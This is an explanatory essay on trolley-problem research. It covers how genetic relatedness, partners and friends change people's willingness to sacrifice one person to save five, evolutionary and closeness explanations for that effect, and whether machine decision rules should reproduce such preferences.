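# Genetic relatedness and other morally irrelevant features in trolley judgments, and the case against copying them into machine decision rules

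## The trolley cases, degrees of relatedness and moral irrelevance

The trolley problem is a set of thought experiments in moral philosophy about killing one person to save several others. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone standing by a lever can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people say that diverting the trolley is acceptable. Psychologists who varied the story found that people are less willing to divert the trolley when the one person is a relative. This finding also matters for machines, because engineers can train them to make decisions using records of human choices, and those records may contain the preference for relatives.

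Here, "the decider" means the person or machine that chooses whether to intervene, and "the lone target" means the one person who dies if the decider intervenes.

### The switch case and the footbridge case

The trolley problem comes from a paper about abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967), in which the trolley was a tram. The English philosopher Philippa Foot wanted to examine an old Catholic doctrine, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to bring about a death that one foresees, though it would be wrong to aim at that death. She compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and a single man on the other. In the second, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases,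 one person would die instead of five. Yet we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the single man, while most of us are appalled at the idea of the judge having an innocent man executed.

Foot rejected the doctrine's explanation of this and argued instead that negative duties not to injure people are generally stricter than positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure one man to help others, and his duty to help is not strong enough to justify that.

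The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson turned this passing comparison into a subject of its own. Thomson (1976), in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, gave the problem its name and put a man on a footbridge. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, then set out the two cases in the form that most later writers use:

- **The switch case.** The trolley's driver has fainted. A bystander sees five workmen on the track ahead and has a switch to hand that would turn the trolley onto a side track, where there is one workman.
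- **The footbridge case.** The decider is standing on a footbridge over the track. Only a really heavy weight will stop the trolley, and a very heavy man happens to be leaning over the railing. A little shove would put him in its path.

Thomson believed that the bystander may turn the trolley. Everybody she asked about the footbridge said that pushing the man would be wrong.

The bystander case is a problem for Foot's account. If the bystander leaves the switch alone, he kills nobody and only fails to save five people. If he turns the trolley, he injures one person to help others, like the judge, so Foot's distinction between two kinds of duty implies that he should leave the switch alone. Thomson looked for the difference in how the one person comes to die. The bystander makes something that will kill people anyway threaten fewer of them, and turning a trolley onto another track does not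 in itself infringe anybody's rights, whereas toppling a man off a bridge does, even if he lands unhurt. Lillehammer notes in *The Trolley Problem*, a recent collection of essays, that Thomson later came to deny that the bystander may turn the trolley at all.

Experimenters have borrowed Thomson's method more than her answers. She changes one detail of a case, keeps the rest the same, and asks again. In one variant, the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the lone workman's body keeps the trolley from hitting them. Some people feel more uneasy about turning the trolley in this case. In another, wobbling the handrail is enough to tip the heavy man off the footbridge, which Thomson thought just as bad as pushing him. A university course handout, *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (2022), describes a variant from the 1976 paper in which the five are track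 workers who get extra pay for the risk, while the lone target is having lunch at a picnic spot where the mayor has guaranteed safety from trolleys. In that case, it may be permissible for the driver to let the trolley run into the five.

A survey can use the same method. The experimenter gives two groups the same paragraph, except that one version says "a stranger" and the other says "your cousin". If people were assigned to the groups at random, the experimenter can attribute a difference in their answers to those words, which is harder to do with real accidents because they always differ in other ways too.

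Even when the rest of the wording stays fixed, what readers imagine may change. "Your cousin" suggests shared holidays, affection and having to face the family afterwards, as well as shared genes. The question can also vary. Thomson asked whether the bystander *may* turn the trolley, whereas a survey might ask whether the respondent *would*. A father could accept that it is permissible to turn the trolley onto his son and truthfully say that he would never do it.

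### Putting a number on relatedness

Biologists measure how closely two people are related with the coefficient of relatedness, r, which is the probability that they share a gene by recent common descent. The measure comes from animal breeding. Sewall Wright, a geneticist at the United States Department of Agriculture, took the worked examples in his 1922 paper *Coefficients of Inbreeding and Relationship* from the pedigrees of bulls. He defined the coefficient as a correlation, with a value of 0 for two random members of a population and 0.50 for brothers.

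The arithmetic rests on one fact. A person has two copies of nearly every gene and passes one of them, at random, to each child. So a particular copy has a one-half chance of crossing any single link between parent and child. To find r, trace each line that runs from one person up to a common ancestor and down again to the other person. Count the links in the line, call that number L, and add up the lines:

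r = sum of (1/2)^L over all lines

If two half-siblings have the same mother, a gene in one of them came from her with probability 1/2, and she passed that same copy to the other with probability 1/2, so their relatedness is 1/4. Full siblings have a second line of the same length through their father, which brings them to 1/2. First cousins share two grandparents. The line through each grandparent goes up two links and down two, which gives 1/16, and the two lines add up to 1/8. When one person is the other's ancestor, the line runs straight down.

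| Relation to the decider | Lines through common ancestors | Links in each | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full sibling | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Half-sibling | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| First cousin | 2 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Stranger | none that is recent | – | about 0 |

The stranger's figure is "about" 0 because any two people have common ancestors if one goes back far enough. But a line through an ancestor ten generations back on both sides has twenty links, so it adds less than one part in a million. Wright's full formula also corrects for inbreeding. It multiplies each line's term by (1 + f_A)/√((1 + f_B)(1 + f_C)), where A is the common ancestor, B and C are the two relatives, and f is each one's coefficient of inbreeding. Anyone whose parents are unrelated has an f of 0, so in ordinary families the multiplier is 1.

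The coefficient r counts only the genetic similarity that recent shared ancestry adds to what all humans have in common. It is not the total share of DNA that two people have in common, which is more than 99 per cent for any two human beings. It also doesn't measure how close people feel. An identical twin has an r of 1, but a spouse or an adopted child usually has an r of about 0.

### What makes a feature morally irrelevant

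A feature of a case is morally irrelevant if changing it alone gives the person deciding no reason to choose differently. In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs (2022) gives hair colour as an example everybody would accept. If the lone workman had red hair instead of brown, the bystander's reasons would be the same.

The number of lives, by contrast, is morally relevant. If the five workmen were not on the main track, a variation Thomson considers, a bystander who turned the trolley onto the one man would have killed him for nothing. Thomson thought that the philosopher John Taurek, who had questioned whether numbers should count when we choose whom to save, might tell the driver to flip a coin, but hardly anyone goes that far. A relevant feature need not be decisive, since the five lives also count for something in the footbridge case and people still refuse to push.

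The definition needs the words "and nothing else" because a morally irrelevant feature can be evidence of a relevant one. Thomson imagines that the five men on the track are Mafia members dressed as workmen, who have tied the one workman to the other track in the hope that somebody will turn the trolley onto him. That would be a good reason to leave the switch alone. Clothing is in itself as irrelevant as hair, but a decider who noticed that the men's clothes did not fit could learn something relevant from it.

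Königs draws a distinction that helps show how we can tell which features are irrelevant. Case intuitions are immediate verdicts on particular stories, such as "don't push him", while other judgments are more general, such as "hair colour doesn't matter". If researchers found that our case intuitions shifted with the victim's hair colour, we would conclude that something had gone wrong with the intuitions, not that hair colour matters. Thomson reasons this way about the loop case, where she sets the unease aside because she cannot believe that "that extra bit of track makes a major moral difference".

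Case intuitions can also correct judgments about which features matter. People are much less sure whether it matters that a harm is intended and not merely foreseen, and Königs allows that a steady pattern in case intuitions could justify thinking that it does. But he would discount trolley intuitions across the board, because decades of work have produced no principle that fits them all and he expects that whatever drives them will turn out to be arbitrary. The hair-colour argument doesn't support going that far, since one could discard only the intuitions that follow hair colour. Kinship is a harder case than hair colour or headcount, and philosophers dispute whether it is morally irrelevant.

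### Reasons that belong to one decider

Part of the difficulty is that kinship, unlike red hair, depends on both the lone target and the person at the switch. If a stranger takes over the switch from the workman's cousin, the workman is no longer related to the person deciding, though nothing about him has changed.

Philosophers call reasons that depend on the decider in this way agent-relative. They hold for a particular decider because of that decider's own relationships or position. Imagine a girl drowning in a pond, with her father on one bank and a passer-by on the other, both able to swim. Both have a reason to go in, which is that she will otherwise die. This reason is agent-neutral because it holds for anyone who could help. The father seems to have a further, agent-relative reason, which is that she is *his* daughter. With only one child in the water, the extra reason makes no practical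 difference, since both men should jump in. It would matter if a second child were drowning just as close by and there were time to reach only one. The passer-by could pick either child, but most people would not expect the father to choose at random.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2005) separates three main ways of drawing the distinction and finds faults in each, but the pond example is enough for trolley cases. It also shows that we may need to ask for whom a feature is irrelevant, because the same feature might give one decider a reason and another none.

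### Decision rules, and three questions to keep apart

A machine that has to choose needs a decision rule, which is a fixed mapping from the features of a situation to an action. A programmer can write one by hand, and it can be very short.

> If acting would leave fewer people dead than not acting, act.
> Otherwise, do nothing.

A rule that only minimizes the number of deaths gives the same output if the stranger on the side track is replaced by a cousin, or if his hair is red instead of brown. But it also gives the same output for the switch and the footbridge, so a machine that followed it would push the man off the footbridge. Leaving a feature out of a rule is as much a moral decision as including one. When a computer instead fits a rule to a large number of human choices, nobody may have decided which features should count.

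For any feature that might go into a rule, there are three things to ask:

1. Does changing the feature change what people say?
2. Ought it to change what they do?
3. Should a machine copy the effect?

Experiments can show which features our trolley judgments respond to, but they cannot show on their own whether those features matter morally. If red-haired workmen fared worse in a survey, we would learn something about the respondents but nothing about what red-haired people are owed. Königs draws much the same distinction between a descriptive problem and a philosophical one.

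How a machine should decide is a separate question from what a person ought to do, though people tend to conflate the two. A program built to forecast survey answers should reproduce every quirk in them, including any effect of hair colour, or it will forecast badly. The same does not hold for a machine that acts on its output. Even if a father is right to spare his son, it does not follow that a machine at the switch should do so on his behalf. The machine has no genetic relatives, so if kinship is to count, somebody has to specify whose kin, perhaps the owner's or those of whoever is on board.

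The circumstances of the choice also differ, and Königs lists several contrasts between trolley stories and crashes involving self-driving cars. The bystander decides alone, in a split second, about one event with a certain outcome, while engineers, lawyers and politicians settle a car's behaviour together, long in advance, for a great many events with uncertain outcomes. A father who leaves the switch alone favours his son once, but a rule that did this for him would favour every owner's relatives each time the case came up, at the expense of other people's relatives.

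## What the experiments on relatedness found

In the early 1990s, psychologists began changing who stood on the side track. For *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993) gave university students a questionnaire with two dilemmas and varied whose lives were at stake. The answers depended most on whether the victims were human, whether they were Nazis, and what the psychologists called inclusive fitness. The number of lives had less influence.

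Inclusive fitness is an individual's success in passing on genes, counted through its own offspring and its effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness (r). The questionnaire tested it only loosely. *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal* (Topolski, Weaver and colleagues, 2013) summarizes the design and lists friends alongside kin under inclusive fitness, although friends usually share no recent ancestors. *A preliminary cross-cultural study of moral intuitions* (O'Neill and Petrinovich, 1998) put similar dilemmas to students at National Taiwan University. The students answered much as several American samples had, and the same features affected their answers.

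In 1994, Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama used a burning building instead of a trolley. Participants imagined three people in different rooms and ranked them by how likely they would be to rescue each one. The inclination to help dropped steeply as relatedness (r) fell from 0.5 to 0. It dropped much less when the three people only wanted a small favour, such as fetching an item from a shop.

### One story per person

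Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution and the Trolley Problem*, saw two weaknesses in this earlier work. The first was that each participant had answered questions about several victims, so anyone who read about a stranger and then a brother could guess what the experimenters were comparing. The second, in their view, was that no one had systematically varied the degree of relatedness.

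The researchers recruited participants at a farmers' market in a suburban American community and gave each person one story. In it, a madman has tied five people to a trolley track, and the reader can flip a switch to send the trolley down another track. One version ended, "Unfortunately, your 20 year-old male cousin is tied to that track." Participants ticked yes or no to say whether they would flip the switch, answering as quickly as they could.

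The participants were 652 people, 239 men and 413 women, aged 15 to 86. The 32 versions of the story combined four degrees of relatedness with four ages and two sexes, and 17 to 25 people read each version. To fill every combination, the psychologists had to use different family members at different ages.

| r | Aged 2 | Aged 20 | Aged 45 | Aged 70 | Would flip the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
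| 0 | Stranger | Stranger | Stranger | Stranger | 77.4% |
| 0.125 | Cousin | Cousin | Cousin | Great-uncle or great-aunt | 51.8% |
| 0.25 | Nephew or niece | Half-sibling | Uncle or aunt | Grandparent | 47.4% |
| 0.5 | Son or daughter | Brother or sister | Father or mother | Father or mother | 34.3% |

About three-quarters of the people who read about a stranger would have sacrificed the lone target, compared with about a third of those who read about a parent, child or full sibling (a gap of 43 percentage points).

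The lone target's age also mattered, mainly when the target was very young. Only 34.0% would flip the switch onto a two-year-old, compared with 56.2% for a 20-year-old, 58.5% for a 45-year-old and 62.0% for a 70-year-old. Men were more willing to flip the switch than women (61.5% against 47.9%), but the lone target's sex made no detectable difference. The psychologists looked for interactions, such as a stronger effect of relatedness among women, and found none. With about twenty readers per version, they could easily have missed a modest interaction.

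### Working out a prediction

Bleske-Rechek and colleagues summarized the results with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no answer. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights that apply, and converts the total into a probability. If the total is x, the predicted chance of a yes is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The published model starts from a constant of 0.164. It adds 2.039 if the lone target is a stranger, 0.769 if r is 0.125, 0.567 if r is 0.25, and nothing if r is 0.5. It subtracts 0.299 if the lone target is 20 years old and 0.661 if the person answering is a woman. A total of 0 gives a 50% chance, and larger totals bring the chance closer to 100%.

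Take a man who reads about a 20-year-old stranger:

x = 0.164 + 2.039 − 0.299 = 1.904, so p ≈ 87%

If the 20-year-old is his brother or sister, the 2.039 drops out:

x = 0.164 − 0.299 = −0.135, so p ≈ 47%

The same calculation gives 65% for a cousin and 61% for a half-sibling. For a woman, the predictions are about 78% for the stranger and 31% for the sibling. The model subtracts 0.661 from her total in both cases, but this changes the probability more when the total is near 0 than when it is high.

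The paper gives the weight for a two-year-old, relative to a 70-year-old, as +1.353, but the sign should be negative. With the printed weight, the model predicts that 82% of men would send the trolley into their own two-year-old child and only 54% into a 70-year-old parent. But in the paper's reported percentages, people were far less willing to sacrifice a two-year-old than a 70-year-old. With a minus sign, the prediction for the two-year-old child falls to 23%, which fits the data.

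### Where the fall happens

Willingness to flip the switch falls with each increase in genetic relatedness (r), but more than half of the total drop occurs between a stranger and a cousin.

| Step in r | Fall in the share who would flip |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.125 | 25.6 points |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 4.4 points |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 13.1 points |

If willingness fell linearly as r rose, a cousin would get a quarter of the protection a sibling gets, or about 11 points, because a cousin's r is a quarter of a sibling's. The actual figure is more than twice that.

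The middle step may not be real. Each degree of relatedness had roughly 160 readers, and two groups of that size can easily differ by four points by chance. The evidence for the last step is stronger, since the regression finds a statistically significant difference between r = 0.25 and r = 0.5 (p = 0.018). The data therefore support a distinction between strangers, more distant relatives and the closest relatives better than a smooth slope, although a smooth curve could also fit the four points.

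This matters for any explanation based on Hamilton's rule, which weights the benefit of helping a relative in proportion to r, and for any claim that people have r itself in mind. Few shoppers at a farmers' market would know that a half-sibling and a grandparent have the same coefficient.

### Romantic partners

Bleske-Rechek and colleagues ran a second experiment with 956 students, 19 years old on average, whom they approached on orientation day at a public university. In this story, the five people are passengers on a trolley whose brakes have failed, and the student can pull a lever to steer it into a sandpit. Someone about the student's age is standing on the track to the sandpit. In a quarter of the versions, that person is the student's current romantic partner.

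Overall, 66% of the students said they would pull the lever. Their answers depended heavily on whether the lone target was a partner and whether the student had a partner in real life.

| Lone target | Students in a relationship | Students not in a relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Sex not stated | 72.6% | 77.3% |
| Same sex as the student | 77.1% | 80.3% |
| Opposite sex | 74.5% | 73.7% |
| Romantic partner | 24.8% | 50.0% |

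Students in a relationship were even less willing to sacrifice a partner, whose r is normally about 0, than the market shoppers were to sacrifice a parent, child or sibling. The two results come from different stories and samples, so the ranking is uncertain, but the reluctance clearly doesn't require shared genes. The psychologists had predicted the reluctance to sacrifice a partner on evolutionary grounds, because a partner offers a chance to reproduce. They had also expected it to be stronger among students who had a partner and could picture a particular person.

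In the second experiment, men and women pulled the lever about equally often, which is a reason to give little weight to the sex difference found at the farmers' market.

Hernández Blasi (2022), in *Whose Life Do You Save?*, asked 200 Spanish students whether they would save their partner or a relative if they could rescue only one from a disaster such as a house fire or a car crash. On average, they chose the partner 12% of the time when the alternative was their own child, 31% when it was a sibling and 76% when it was a cousin. A child and a full sibling both have an r of 0.5, so the difference between 12% and 31% must come from something other than relatedness, perhaps the child's age or a parent's responsibility. Men chose the partner more often than women did (47% against 33%).

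The students chose between one life and another, and nobody had to let five people die to save a partner. The figures therefore show how the students ranked people, but not how many strangers each person was worth to them.

### Limits of the farmers' market experiment

The most obvious limit is that nobody was in danger. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues replied that real emergencies are too rare and unpredictable to study in this way, and that their participants found the scene easy to imagine. Many wanted to talk about the exact person the story had made them think of. This is some evidence that they took the question seriously, but it also suggests that they were answering based on everything they knew and felt about a particular brother rather than on a degree of genetic relatedness (r = 0.5).

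Some evidence comes from choices with real consequences, though not from trolley problems. *Nepotistic Preferences in a Computerized Trolley Problem* (Thompson and Fitzgerald, 2017) describes work by Madsen and colleagues, who found that people would endure pain for longer to help close relatives. MIT Sloan (2022) announced that an experiment with monetary transactions between people of varying relatedness strongly supported Hamilton's rule. Neither experiment shows what people would do at a real trolley switch, but both make it less likely that people favor kin only when answering surveys.

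A more specific problem is that family roles vary within a degree of relatedness. Every degree included all four ages, so age alone cannot explain the overall effect of r. But at an r of 0.5, the two-year-old is always the reader's own child and the 20-year-old is always a sibling. If readers protect the child more, we cannot tell how much of that is due to the child's age and how much to being the parent. The 0.25 group likewise mixes half-siblings with nieces, uncles and grandmothers, and people may be very close to some of these relatives and hardly know others.

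Some readers must also have read about relatives they could not have. The paper does not mention matching stories to readers, so a teenager might have read about a two-year-old daughter, or a man of 80 about his 45-year-old father. Such mismatches probably weaken the effect, just as students without a partner were less protective of an imaginary one.

The story also gave no details about the five people on the main track. Most readers presumably took them for strangers, but some may have pictured people like themselves or wondered why a madman had chosen these five. Who the five are can affect judgments considerably. *Hamilton vs Kant* made all six people brothers in some versions, and participants were more willing to kill a brother than a stranger.

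Finally, all the shoppers came from one American community. The 77.4% who would sacrifice a stranger is not a figure to expect everywhere.

### Relatives and strangers in France and China

Hao, Liu and Li (2015), in *Latent Fairness in Adults' Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, tested 999 students in China across three experiments. The students said what they *should* do in both the switch and footbridge cases. The one person who could be sacrificed was a stranger, a relative, a best friend, a person the student disliked or a criminal.

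In the first experiment, 65 students heard a mild version in which a large ball was rolling towards five people and would badly hurt them. In the switch case, 27 students would have sent the ball towards a stranger but not towards a relative, and only one would have done the reverse, a net difference of 40 percentage points. The second experiment, with 306 students, replaced the ball with a train that would kill people. There, 120 students would have spared only the relative and 7 only the stranger, a net difference of 37 points.

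Both results are close to the 43 points that separated strangers from the closest relatives at the farmers' market. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Chinese students read only "your relative" and could think of anyone from a parent to a distant cousin. They were also less willing to sacrifice a stranger than the people at the market were. In the second experiment, the gap was only 14 points in the footbridge case, largely because most students would not push even a stranger.

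In these two experiments, each student answered all five questions, a weakness that Bleske-Rechek and colleagues had tried to avoid. In the third, Hao and colleagues therefore divided 628 students into five groups and told each group about only one kind of lone target. Students in the relative group were still clearly less willing to do harm than students in the stranger group, so the effect does not depend on letting people compare a relative with a stranger.

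Participants favored a best friend almost as much as a relative. In the second experiment, friends had a 33-point advantage over strangers in the switch case, compared with 37 points for relatives. When each student read about only one person, the difference between friend and relative disappeared. Criminals fared worse than strangers in the first two experiments, by 20 and 11 points in the switch case, so information about the lone target can also make people more willing to sacrifice him.

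Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, had already found a similar effect in France. They gave 240 students 15 dilemmas in which harming one or a few people would help a larger number. For each dilemma, the students said whether the act was acceptable and whether they would do it. The table shows the average share of answers in favour of sacrificing the victim.

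| Victim | "Would you do it?" | "Is it acceptable?" |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, child or sibling | 30% | 38% |
| Uncle, cousin or similar | 40% | 42% |
| Close friend | 49% | 43% |
| Unrelated person, such as the baker | 58% | 50% |

Two table captions in the paper are swapped, so these figures appear under a heading about the number of people saved. The letters beside the rows match the versions described in the methods, which shows that the figures are for closeness.

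The two columns bear on the difference between what a person *may* do and what they *would* do in Thomson's cases. Closeness to the victim changed what the students said they would do by 28 points, but changed what they called acceptable by only 12. More students said they would sacrifice a stranger than called it acceptable, but fewer said they would sacrifice a parent, child or sibling than called that acceptable. Some evidently thought that sacrificing a close relative was acceptable but knew they wouldn't do it.

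*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports an even sharper contrast, in which closeness strongly affected choices but had no clear effect on judgments. The results from China fit this less well, since Hao and colleagues asked what students should do and still found a gap of about 40 points. "Should" may fall between the two French questions, because a person can think an act acceptable without thinking they ought to do it. Either way, a survey that asks people what they would do is likely to overstate how far they endorse favouring relatives as a moral principle.

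### Siblings, cousins and friends

Experiments in several countries have found that people protect close relatives more than strangers, across different stories and whether participants read one version or many. The evidence for finer distinctions is weaker. In most experiments, people protect siblings more than cousins, but the size of that difference varies, as does where friends rank.

In the French figures, more distant relatives fall between friends and the closest family. As at the farmers' market, more than half of the total drop, 18 of 28 points, is between strangers and these relatives. But friends fall halfway between those two groups, even though their r is about 0. Without the row for friends, the results would look like a neat effect of genetic relatedness.

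Thompson and Fitzgerald studied faster decisions. They recruited 102 students in the American Midwest, each of whom had a brother, a sister, male and female cousins, and close friends of both sexes. Each time, two stick figures, each labelled with the name of one of these people, appeared in front of a speeding truck, and the student pressed a key to save one of them. Each pair appeared twice, with the figures' positions swapped. The average response took 0.87 seconds.

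Students saved a sibling over a cousin in 83% of these choices, a sibling over a friend in 77%, and a cousin over a friend in only 46%. The paper's discussion mentions a significant preference for cousins over male friends, but its tests found no significant preference for either male or female cousins. Each choice was between two lives, so the experiment did not test the switch case's conflict between saving five people and sparing one. It does show that people still strongly prefer siblings when they have almost no time to think.

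The effect of meditation appears to follow the same division, with cousins grouped with friends rather than siblings. Psychologists gave half of 312 participants a guided mindfulness exercise before a trolley problem. The exercise made people more willing to divert the trolley onto a stranger, a friend or a cousin, but made no difference when the lone target was a sibling or a romantic partner.

*Influences of kinship on Moral Dilemma Decision-Making* (2015), a Chinese experiment that also recorded brain activity, found that participants chose to rescue a father more often and more quickly than an uncle or an acquaintance.

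Topolski and colleagues found a different spacing again when they asked 573 people whether they would save a person or a pet from an oncoming bus. The percentages below show how many of the women, who made up about two-thirds of the sample, would save their own pet instead of the person.

| Person in front of the bus | Women who would save their own pet |
|---|---|
| Foreign tourist | 44.9% |
| Stranger from the same town | 41.9% |
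| Distant cousin | 27.3% |
| Best friend | 11.9% |
| Grandparent | 4.8% |
| Sibling | 4.6% |

Men's figures were lower but followed the same order. Participants were much more likely to save a best friend than a distant cousin. They saved grandparents as often as siblings, despite grandparents being half as closely related, but almost everyone saved both, which left little room for a difference. The questions always ran from the foreign tourist to the sibling, which may have encouraged increasingly protective answers.

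People seem to recognize a similar ranking when they judge somebody else's duties. In two experiments with 1,310 people in total, McManus, Mason and Young (2021) found that participants judged the obligation to help to be strongest for a sibling, weaker for a cousin and weakest for a stranger. Both experiments were about ordinary helping, not about killing one person to save five.

The order of sibling, cousin and stranger was fairly consistent across these experiments, but the sizes of the gaps between them varied. At the farmers' market, the largest gap was between strangers and cousins. In the truck task, it was between cousins and siblings, and cousins fared no better than friends. A formula that turned r into a fixed amount of reluctance would fit one of these data sets but not the other.

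### When a machine makes the choice

In all of these experiments, the person making the decision is the one whose relative is involved. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Differential Interpersonal Relationships on People' Expectations for Moral Decision-Making*, instead asked 185 people in China about a self-driving car. The car is carrying five passengers towards a landslide and can save them only by swerving into a stranger. In one version the five include the car's owner, in another they include a friend of the owner, and in the third all five are strangers.

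Participants were most likely to expect the car to save its passengers when the owner was on board, less likely when the owner's friend was, and least likely when all five were strangers. They also rated machines that showed favouritism as more moral than machines that decided fairly. Wu and colleagues did not vary kinship, and the personal tie was to one of the five rather than to the lone target. Still, their participants apparently thought a machine with no family of its own should take account of its owner's relationships.

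## Why relatedness changes the answer

Psychologists have three main explanations for why people protect a relative at the switch. One is inclusive fitness, the idea that natural selection favoured ancestors who protected people carrying copies of their genes. Another is emotional closeness, since most people love their sister more than they love a stranger. The third is obligation, the belief that we owe our family protection whether or not we feel close to them.

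All three explanations could be true at once. Inclusive fitness explains why a disposition evolved, and evolution could have worked through either of the psychological explanations, closeness or obligation. But the three predict different results when two people differ only in relatedness, only in closeness, or only in obligation.

| Comparison | Inclusive fitness | Closeness | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
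| A sister and an equally close friend | Protect the sister more | No difference | Protect the sister more |
| A cousin the decider hasn't seen for years and a stranger | Protect the cousin more | Little or no difference | Protect the cousin more |
| A genetic sister and an equally close adopted sister | Protect the genetic sister more | No difference | No difference |
| A romantic partner and a stranger | No difference | Protect the partner more | Protect the partner more |
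| The same relative, when the decider's job demands impartiality | No change | No change | Protect the relative less |

The inclusive fitness column assumes that people respond to r and nothing else, which is stricter than most evolutionary psychologists would accept.

### Hamilton's rule at the switch

In 1964, the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping others at a cost to oneself. His rule, as Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar (2013) give it in *Going That Extra Mile*, is:

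r × B > C

C is the reproductive success the helper loses, and B is the reproductive success the recipient gains. A gene that makes people helpful can spread through the recipient's children as well as the helper's if the recipient also has a copy, and r is the probability that they do. Selection therefore favors helping a full sibling when the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses, and helping a first cousin when the cousin gains more than eight times that loss.

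The decider at the switch risks nothing personally, but can trade one person's life for five others. To apply the rule, multiply each life by that person's r and compare the two sides. The decider should flip the switch if:

5 × r of the five > r of the lone target

Under Hamilton's rule, the left side is about 0 when the five are strangers. The right side is 0.5 for a brother and 0.125 for a cousin, so nobody should flip the switch onto any relative. Yet about half of the people at the farmers' market would have sacrificed a cousin, and a third would have sacrificed a parent, child or sibling. The rule also doesn't explain why most people sacrifice a stranger, because then both sides are about 0 and there is no reason to touch the switch. At best, it explains why people hold back, so the wish to save the five must have another source.

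An obvious repair is to add some concern for everybody. Suppose the decider gives every life a basic weight s, in the same units as r, and gives a relative's life an extra r. The decider then flips the switch when 5s > s + r, which simplifies to:

s > r/4

The threshold for s is about 0.03 for a cousin, 0.06 for a half-sibling and 0.125 for a full sibling. If people differ in how much they care about strangers, more of them will pass the cousin's threshold than the sibling's, so willingness will fall gradually as r rises. Matching the farmers' market results would require about half of the shoppers to have an s above 0.03 and about a third to have one above 0.125.

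The repaired model fits the data, but it would fit almost any falling curve, because nobody has measured s separately and we can choose whatever spread of values makes the model fit. The only part of the original prediction left is that willingness should not rise with relatedness (r).

Evolutionary psychologists also note that people cannot see genes and must rely on cues. Pollet and colleagues mention growing up in the same house, seeing one's mother care for a newborn, and resemblance in face or personality. These cues can mislead, since an adopted brother provides some of them and a cousin raised abroad provides few. That may explain why everyday behaviour follows r only roughly. It explains less about answers to a questionnaire, where respondents are told that the person on the track is a cousin.

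Navarick and Moreno (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, propose a different extension. They suggest that the tendency to preserve one's genes might cover strangers too, since all humans share 99.9% of their genes. This would explain concern for the five, but it would also wrongly predict that everybody would sacrifice a sibling to save them, because five strangers would count for 4.995 and a sibling for just under 1.

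### Five brothers against one

Hamilton's rule predicts people's judgments better when all six people are the decider's brothers. The five count for 2.5 and the one for 0.5, so the decider should sacrifice the one. In *Hamilton vs Kant*, Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein put cases like this to 1,290 people, who were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. So relatedness makes people care more about saving relatives as well as more reluctant to harm them, and saving five brothers outweighs harming one.

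But participants were also more willing to kill one friend to save five friends, and friends have a genetic relatedness (r) of about 0. Closeness predicts both results, while inclusive fitness has to be combined with reciprocal altruism, the theory that helping a friend benefits the helper because the friend may return the favour.

Kurzban and his colleagues tested the broader idea that moral rules, such as the one against killing, evolved as rough shortcuts for benefiting kin and allies. If so, people should keep to the rule most strictly when the lives of brothers and friends are at stake, but participants did the opposite. According to Navarick and Moreno, participants also rated killing the brother and killing the stranger as equally wrong, even though the relationship changed what they would do.

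*Evolutionary Explanations for Altruism and Morality* (2012) makes the same distinction in theoretical terms, between why people evolved to help others and why they evolved to follow moral norms. Explaining the first may not explain the second.

### How much closeness explains

If closeness accounts for the whole effect of genetic relatedness (r), then r should make no difference among relatives to whom a person feels equally close. Researchers can test this by asking people how close they feel to each relative and then checking whether r still predicts whom they help.

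In *Emotional Closeness as a Mediator of the Effect of Genetic Relatedness*, Korchmaros and Kenny (2001) asked college students which family members they would be most likely to help in a life-threatening situation. Emotional closeness explained only part of the effect of relatedness.

Curry, Roberts and Dunbar (2013), in *Altruism in social networks*, asked 111 people how close they felt to 12 friends and family members, and how willing they would be to make sacrifices for each. People were more generous to relatives than to equally close friends, a difference Curry and colleagues called a "kinship premium".

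Both studies relied on what people said they would do, whereas Pollet and colleagues looked at how people actually travel to see their relatives. They surveyed 355 people in Germany and the Netherlands, who listed 4,867 living biological relatives between them. For each relative, participants gave the travel time, the date of their last meeting and a closeness rating from 1 to 10.

People travelled further to keep up weekly contact with parents, children and siblings than with anyone else. The chance that they travelled further to see one of these relatives was 92% when compared with a second cousin, 88% with a first cousin, and 82% with an uncle, grandparent or half-sibling. Once Pollet and colleagues accounted for closeness, the differences among more distant relatives disappeared, but parents, children and siblings still differed from the rest. The results for monthly contact were nearly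 the same, except that a difference between relatives at r = 0.25 and r = 0.125 also remained.

This suggests that closeness explains why we treat a grandparent differently from a cousin, but not why we treat a sister differently from both. However, one rating out of ten is a crude measure of closeness, and controlling for it removes only part of closeness's influence. Some of the kinship premium may therefore be closeness that the rating didn't capture. Visits also differ from sacrifices because the traveller usually enjoys them too.

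Emotional closeness may matter less when the stakes are higher. Bressan, Colarelli and Cavalieri (2009) compared help among full siblings, half-siblings and stepsiblings. Closeness was the best predictor of who would help when helping did not endanger the helper's life. When it did, closeness mattered only among stepsiblings. A trolley problem also involves life and death, although the decider's own life is safe.

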